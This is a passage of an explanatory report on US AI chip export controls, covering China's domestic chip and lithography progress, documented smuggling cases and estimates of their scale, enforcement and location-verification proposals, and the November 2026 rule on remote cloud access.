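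Huawei has also partly worked around its shortage of HBM. In 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was about right, but Huawei put slower memory into half of its chips and reserved them for the part of inference in which a model reads its input, where memory speed matters least. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips depends on that decision. Restricting a scarce component is less effective when a worse substitute is adequate for some uses.

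### Chinese lithography in late 2026

In 2026, China moved from prototypes to production of its own chipmaking machines, but only in the older DUV technology. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that the country had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which place water between the lens and the wafer to get finer patterns. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported that the aim is to make five a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

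In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei were testing the first of these machines. Huawei pays for much of the work and persuades fabs to try the results. A Bernstein analyst described its role as "project management", which China's scattered suppliers had lacked. The machine's projection lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, the lenses reached China some other way, and the country still has no replacement for one of the most difficult parts.

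Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source with, by its own account, 90% Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Its output is 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's machines, and a weak source takes too long to print each wafer. A complete Chinese EUV prototype also exists, but James notes that it has not made any chips.

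### Is China close to self-sufficiency?

*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists several Chinese advances within a few months. CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, and Huawei brought its next AI chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Another designer, MetaX, began mass production of an AI chip using an entirely domestic manufacturing process. Xiang Ligang, an industry expert, called the momentum "unstoppable".

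CXMT's history gives this view some support. The company began in 2016 with patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German company, and hired engineers who had worked at foreign memory makers. The city of Hefei kept funding CXMT while the company lost about $5 billion. Within ten years, CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Private investors would probably not have waited that long, and China can afford to fund lithography in the same way.

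Ma also cites the value of China's chip exports, which nearly doubled to $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026. That is weaker evidence, because memory prices rose steeply in the same period. Liu Gang, another expert in the article, concedes that China's advanced manufacturing still lags behind the world's leaders.

Specialists outside China are more doubtful. South Korean professors interviewed in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, think some of the announcements are meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said that China claimed to have a DUV machine years ago but that he had yet to hear of it in mass production. Experts doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years.

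Huawei's plans suggest it doesn't expect to have EUV soon either. It intends to increase density by stacking two or more layers of transistors, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip made this way should arrive in 2030, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced layers two years before Huawei's first attempt. But American export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, including those from the leading suppliers in Austria and the Netherlands. A regime focused on lithography wouldn't stop Huawei from using this method.

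China is thus fairly close to making adequate AI chips without foreign help, but years away from making the best ones or matching Nvidia's output. Whether that is enough depends on what China wants the chips for.

### How much output does one capability take?

A state needs only enough chips for the capability it wants, even if it makes far fewer than Nvidia. The 240,000 chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months.

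Huawei's chips may not reach that efficiency. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. At half the efficiency, the Grok 4 run would take four months instead of two. Poor software can delay a project for a year, but it seems an unreliable basis for a control regime.

Smaller training runs need far fewer chips. Huawei planned to start shipping a system of 8,192 linked Ascend 950 chips in late 2026. One such system could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in about three weeks, or six weeks at half the efficiency. Eight 950DT chips would have enough memory to run one copy of the trained model, so the 240,000 chips could run 30,000 copies at once.

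Limits on production do more to keep China from the newest capabilities. If the compute for frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a run in mid-2028 will need about 9 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Huawei's entire output that year, using Chinese HBM, would be about 1 million. Better training methods would reduce the requirement to that level in two years if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, or in one year if they cut it tenfold. Adding the 2 million H100-equivalents that China already had at the end of 2025 would shorten the delay to about one year or six months, respectively.

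Smaller states that depend on foreign suppliers would need decades and tens of billions of dollars to get as far as China has. Control over the allied supply chain could keep new chips from them for a long time, unless China sold them some. China could supply a friendly government with a few thousand chips using less than 1% of Huawei's output.

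## How are restricted chips smuggled, and how many get through?

Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so Chinese companies have a strong reason to want Nvidia chips, including those that US law forbids them to buy. By 2025, Chinese developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of their 22 notable models whose hardware is known, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security. China imported many of its foreign chips legally, but smugglers brought in others. Anyone who sends an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, to mainland China or Hong Kong needs a US licence.

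### From a lawful order to a Chinese data centre

A typical scheme starts with an order that the seller can lawfully fill. A company in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia buys servers, each usually holding eight AI chips, and declares that it will use them itself. The buyer may be a shell company, or a working cloud company that keeps some of the chips and passes on the rest. After delivery, the company or its shipping agent repacks the servers and sends them to China with papers that hide their contents. Some Chinese sellers have told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys.

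Inside China the trade is fairly open, because selling these chips is legal there. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers consider these figures unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the H100's release price, the markup on the eight chips in one server would be $136,000 to $272,000.

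Many shipments are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of eight H100s, which could run a copy of a model with a trillion parameters. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026, often as one item in a much larger contract.

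### Supermicro

The biggest case so far concerns servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers in its own name for customers in China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company, whose shipping agent repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth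 of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or one chip for every $31,000 spent. At that rate, the servers sent in those few weeks would have contained about 16,000 chips.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

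Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says its employees deceived it.

### Megaspeed and Operation Gatekeeper

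The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is less direct. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

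Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Texas, was much smaller but has led to guilty pleas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the businessman Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global entered theirs in October 2025. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using falsified shipping papers and more than $50 million sent from China. Officials seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

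Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Tom Gong, who were in custody awaiting trial in December 2025. Workers at American warehouses had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. In this case the diversion began inside the United States, where a seller needs no export licence to deliver to a domestic buyer.

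Authorities in Asia have brought cases too. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges in a case involving an Nvidia manager.

### How many chips are in the known cases?

Epoch AI collected 12 smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, using court documents and press investigations. It left out attempts known to have failed.

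| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Singapore fraud case | about 15,600 | about 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | about 13,000 | about 13,000 |

Epoch AI's total is about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to roughly a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine tenths of that total, but no court has established how many chips from either case reached China. For Hao Global, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea agreement treats as having arrived.

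### How many cases never come to light?

The list can't include smuggling that nobody has discovered. To allow for it, Epoch AI scales up the known cases:

smuggled chips = alleged diversion × share that reached China ÷ share of diversion that came to light

Epoch AI draws each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times and looks at the spread of results. Using the middle of each range instead gives much the same answer. For example, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, so the middle value is three quarters. Adding three quarters of those servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the other cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to 152,000.

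The last step is to divide by the share of diversion that became known. Epoch AI's middle value for that share is about 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

| Share that came to light | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simple version nearly reproduces that range, so the detection rate is the most important assumption, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments.

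### Counting from the Chinese side

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found 70 to 100 vendors in 2024, and Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150. Its range for yearly sales per vendor is much wider, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Seventy-five vendors with 1,500 chips each would sell about 113,000 a year.

Epoch AI allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The Financial Times had found that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally in those months, and that one vendor sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI then adds chips that companies smuggle in for themselves without a broker, assuming that brokers handle about 82% of the trade.

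This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the first because court documents often include exact quantities. The combined median is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the higher of the two medians because both distributions have a long upper tail, which raises the average.

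The two methods roughly agree, but this is only mildly reassuring because their ranges are so wide that they would have agreed for almost any plausible amount of smuggling. Both methods also depend on the same few newspapers.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers, and front companies that operate as real cloud providers and order directly from server makers. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended this work to 2025, and Epoch AI compares the results with its own.

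| H100-equivalents | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Through 2025 | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

(Medians of lopsided distributions don't add up exactly, which is why the yearly figures fall short of the totals.)

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but 23% higher in chips, so much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share were older chips. The Supermicro indictment mentions Blackwell chips, which supports Epoch AI's view.

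The estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took the idea and several numbers for its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

### Is three percent a lot?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, which is about a third of China's compute and about 3% of the world's. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would be more than half of China's compute. Even the bottom of the range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is four times the number of H100s needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days.

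Smuggled chips are spread across many buyers, though. One Chinese vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Such orders are too small for frontier training but still useful. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. By the earlier calculation, Kimi K2.5 needed about 850 H100s for 100 days, so the chips in that order could train a similar model in about five weeks.

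The number of chips smuggled also grows with production. Nvidia is expected to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 3% of that would be 690,000, more than the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. To keep the number smuggled in 2026 below the 73,000 in the Grok 4 calculation, enforcement would have to cut the share to about 0.3%. Epoch AI makes no forecast, but it notes that the recent prosecutions may have disrupted supply and that US rule changes caused part of the 2025 increase by making smuggling more profitable.

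### What Nvidia says

According to US prosecutors, half a billion dollars' worth of Supermicro servers were on their way to China in the weeks before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's largest systems weighed nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

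Huang changed his position on 3 December 2026, telling the Senate Banking Committee he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and was improving its safeguards. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

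One reason senators questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. But Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about Nvidia's sales and the government's failure to stop them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

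The hearing did not settle how many chips had gone to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, considered this the most important question and found Huang's answers evasive (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for the companies his customers sold to. McGuire wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers. They could then establish how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia, which would replace much of the guesswork in the estimates.

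### Would more inspectors help?

BIS, which enforces the controls, has few resources for the job. Its total budget in 2025 was $191 million, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's yearly enforcement budget of about $55 million. In 2024 the bureau had one export control officer posted in Southeast Asia.

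More money for enforcement would almost certainly pay for itself. The $122 million increase that the White House requested is less than a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and CNAS calculates that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have brought fines of more than $200 million. CNAS also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a programme at the US financial regulator that has led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards seem well suited to smuggling on this scale, because it needs the help of warehouse workers, drivers and office staff who could report it.

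Prosecutions also continue. On 8 December 2026, the US attorney in Manhattan announced new charges against three defendants (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Conspiring to break the export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which may deter people in the United States or in countries that would extradite them, but is much less likely to deter a broker in Shenzhen.

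Prosecutions are also slow compared with AI development. The $510 million in Supermicro servers allegedly left for China in spring 2025, but the charges weren't made public until March 2026. By then, the buyers could have completed three 100-day training runs. A prosecution can stop further shipments, but the chips already delivered stay in China.

Inspections only help if the inspector can tell a real server from a dummy. Checking labels and serial numbers would not have been enough in the Supermicro case. An inspector would have to switch on a random sample of servers and test the chips, which takes more time and technical skill than counting boxes.

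### Should sellers have to know their buyers?

Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A similar duty would require chip sellers to check who owns a buyer, whether the buyer has a data centre and enough electricity for the chips, and who the buyer's own customers are. These checks could catch many smuggling schemes before any chips leave the factory.

Megaspeed would have been a good candidate for such a check. McGuire, citing The New York Times, says its ownership passed to a newly registered Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won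 a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was Singaporean on paper. In 2026, C4ADS examined the owners behind the company and found possible ties to China.

But a duty on Nvidia alone would leave a large gap. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Companies could legally sell to Aivres because US rules did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

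Nvidia's accounts also show that chips can be shipped somewhere other than where the customer is billed. In its 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore brought in $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, according to Caro, but less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there. Nvidia explained that many customers handle their invoices centrally in Singapore. This is an ordinary arrangement, but it means that invoices alone don't show where the chips are.

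CNAS proposes that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, crosses another border or changes owner. A smuggler could still lie, but would have to invent a credible new owner for each batch. For this to work, BIS would need enough staff to read the notices.

A harder problem is that sellers want to make the sale. Supermicro's compliance staff held back shipments, but senior managers allegedly tried to undo the holds. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked at the hearing whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". Large fines would help, because ignoring signs of smuggling would then cost sellers money. Requiring compliance officers to report their suspicions directly to BIS would also help.

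In November 2026 the government took over part of this task with a new rule that requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so officials can examine buyers there before the sale. Smugglers will presumably try other countries. The rule does not cover India, which was on one of the routes that C4ADS traced.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification would let sellers and officials check on a chip after delivery without visiting it. In the version researchers discuss most, a trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The computer checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.

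The time sets a limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in optical fibre. If t is the time for the round trip and c the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than:

d = c × t ÷ 2

If a chip responds after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Real cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than this. A smuggler can delay the response to make the chip look further away but can't make it look closer.

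Timing a chip's replies is accurate enough to show which side of some borders it is on. Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, is almost 1,900 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a chip that answers a computer there within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so an answer would have to arrive there within about a millisecond to rule out China. That would require a trusted computer very near the chip and a fast connection between them. The method can't show which building a chip is in, but knowing the country is usually enough for export controls.

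CNAS wants chip designers to offer this as software, and BIS to require buyers to prove regularly that their chips are outside China before they can import more. An honest owner would not have to reveal the chips' exact address. When chips went missing, BIS would know which ones and who had sold them.

Such a condition would have been a serious obstacle to the alleged Supermicro scheme. A dummy server with convincing labels still has no working chip or key, so it can't respond to a location check. If the Southeast Asian buyer had needed to prove the location of each batch before ordering the next, it might have lost its supply after a few shipments. But a monthly check could have come too late to stop the servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks.

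### The limits of location checks

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet can't respond. Some lawful owners keep their data centres offline for security, so a missing response alone doesn't prove smuggling. Someone would still have to investigate, and if the chip is already in China, US officials can do little except cut off the buyer and the seller.

The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could install it in a computer in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Extracting keys from a modern chip is difficult, and doing it for thousands of chips would be harder. But a government could fund an attempt, and a flaw in the chip's software might expose many keys at once.

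A software update might be enough to add location checks to many of the recent Nvidia data-centre chips already in use, because these contain a key that customers use to check that a chip is genuine. But a smuggler will not install the update, so location checks are mainly useful for future sales. The checks also show only where a chip is, so they would not reveal that a Chinese company was lawfully renting it from abroad.

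In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected publicly that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has apparently been more positive in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relayed the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

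Location checks raise less concern about back doors than the built-in off-switches Nvidia objected to, because a check requires the chip to respond to a query and gives nobody the power to disable it. Foreign customers may still dislike hardware that reports to the US government, and Nvidia could lose sales in countries where it competes with Huawei. Chinese regulators could also use the checks as another reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, though that would hardly trouble supporters of export controls.

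### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July 2026 to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this considerably improved the act's chances of becoming law.

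The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections or statements from companies instead of location signals. The department would have up to a year after the law takes effect to impose a requirement, and would have to do so only as far as is practicable.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training and presents the criticism as a quick reading of the bill, but the Supermicro indictment describes this kind of preparation. If Commerce chose inspections or company statements, the law would add little to the checks that the smugglers allegedly tried to fool in 2025, whereas location signals would be a real change.

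On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill that same week, but it would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it became law by the end of the year and kept the one-year deadline, tracking might not be compulsory until the end of 2027. At its 2026 rate of production, Nvidia would make another 23 million H100-equivalents before then.

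## Does renting chips abroad defeat controls on owning them?

A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle it into China, because the company needs only the results of the computing. US export law generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, and some of China's largest technology companies used them on a scale that few smugglers could match.

### Using a chip from another country

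A cloud provider owns, houses and powers the chips. The customer uploads its program and training data over the internet and starts the job. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with one another but exchange very little with the customer, so engineers in Beijing can run the job about as easily as engineers next door. When training ends, the customer downloads the model's weights. Kimi K2.5's weights are about 500 gigabytes, which would take a little over an hour to download at one gigabit per second.

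Running a finished model abroad is almost as convenient. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from southern Malaysia, so a signal in optical fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice the delay.

### Why export law missed rental

US export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip doesn't move when someone rents it remotely. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from an American law firm, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

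The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much compute most countries could import. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it took 18 months to issue new restrictions. Parekh (2026), in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, argues that a loophole two administrations chose to leave open is a policy choice, not a crime.

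### The rule of November 2026

The new restrictions, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. They regulate the supply of chips rather than cloud services. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre supplying a significant amount of compute to a company from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

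A data centre that imported its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it starts supplying that much compute to Chinese ones. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they continue without a licence, they face "future export restrictions", a serious threat to providers that want more Nvidia chips but less so to those that have enough.

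Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, with 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

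A data centre can therefore supply Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take 26 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But they could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4, in less than four months. The threshold prevents frontier-scale training in a single data centre, but it doesn't prevent a competent developer from following behind the frontier. As training methods improve, the same number of chips will be able to train more capable models each year.

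Other checks apply to rentals of any size. American providers cannot legally serve anyone on the Treasury Department's sanctions list. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

### Data centres in the United States

The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that an American data centre buys at home and rents to a Chinese company. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Under both Biden and Trump, the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware in the United States, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026).

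The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to restrict cloud access as it does exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in early 2026, but it was still not law in early December. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much weaker. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported in June that it would let cloud providers voluntarily notify the Commerce Department of suspected misuse.

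A Chinese company can rent a large number of chips more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia. American officials have far more power over a data centre in Virginia, since they can inspect it or order it to cut off a customer without asking another government. But the customer can still download any model it trains there.

### Which Chinese companies rent abroad?

In the largest well-documented case, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used a provider called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to reports cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of Aolani's previous hardware. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. It also plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia, according to Parekh, who cites The Wall Street Journal.

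| Customer | Place | Chips | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia (Aolani Cloud) | about 36,000 B200s | Apparently, before the new rule; continuing requires a licence |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Nvidia chips, number unknown | Apparently, before the new rule |
| Alibaba | Senawang, Malaysia (planned) | Nvidia servers, number unknown | Only with a licence if above the threshold |

BIS has since made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments like these, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". Wiley's lawyers think export controls did not bar data centres from giving such access before the rule. No court seems likely to settle the matter soon, and until one does, a provider with Chinese customers can't be sure that its past business was legal.

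Estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad are indirect. According to a former White House official cited by Parekh, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, that would buy around 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia has asked its cloud partners outside China to cap Chinese customers' share at levels that have ranged from 30% to 49%. If Chinese companies used 30% of the imported chips, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than they owned at the end of 2025. The true figure could be much lower, because American companies also run data centres in these countries and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere.

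### Rental and smuggling compared

Each B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so ByteDance's 36,000 B200s are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s. That is nearly 30% of the total in the smuggling cases Epoch AI collected for 2024 and 2025. ByteDance's chips could also complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months. Unlike most buyers of smuggled chips, a company that rents chips can get tens of thousands in one place, with fast connections between them and technicians to maintain them.

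A provider can also cut off a tenant at any time, whereas a smuggled chip is permanently outside the government's control. This is a large advantage if the tenant is running a model, because the service stops at once. It helps much less with training, because a tenant keeps any weights it has already downloaded. A government that plans to cut off rentals in a crisis should therefore assume that tenants will keep the models they have trained.

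Restricting one route can push buyers to the other. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) warned that tighter rules on cloud access could increase smuggling, and black-market prices in November 2026 are consistent with that. The price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million while the company was limiting overseas rentals to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

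The new rule has already disrupted the rental business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites a count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects. An operator with thousands of chips, no permitted tenant and a loan to repay is the kind of seller a smuggler would look for, so it would be useful for officials to record where these chips go.

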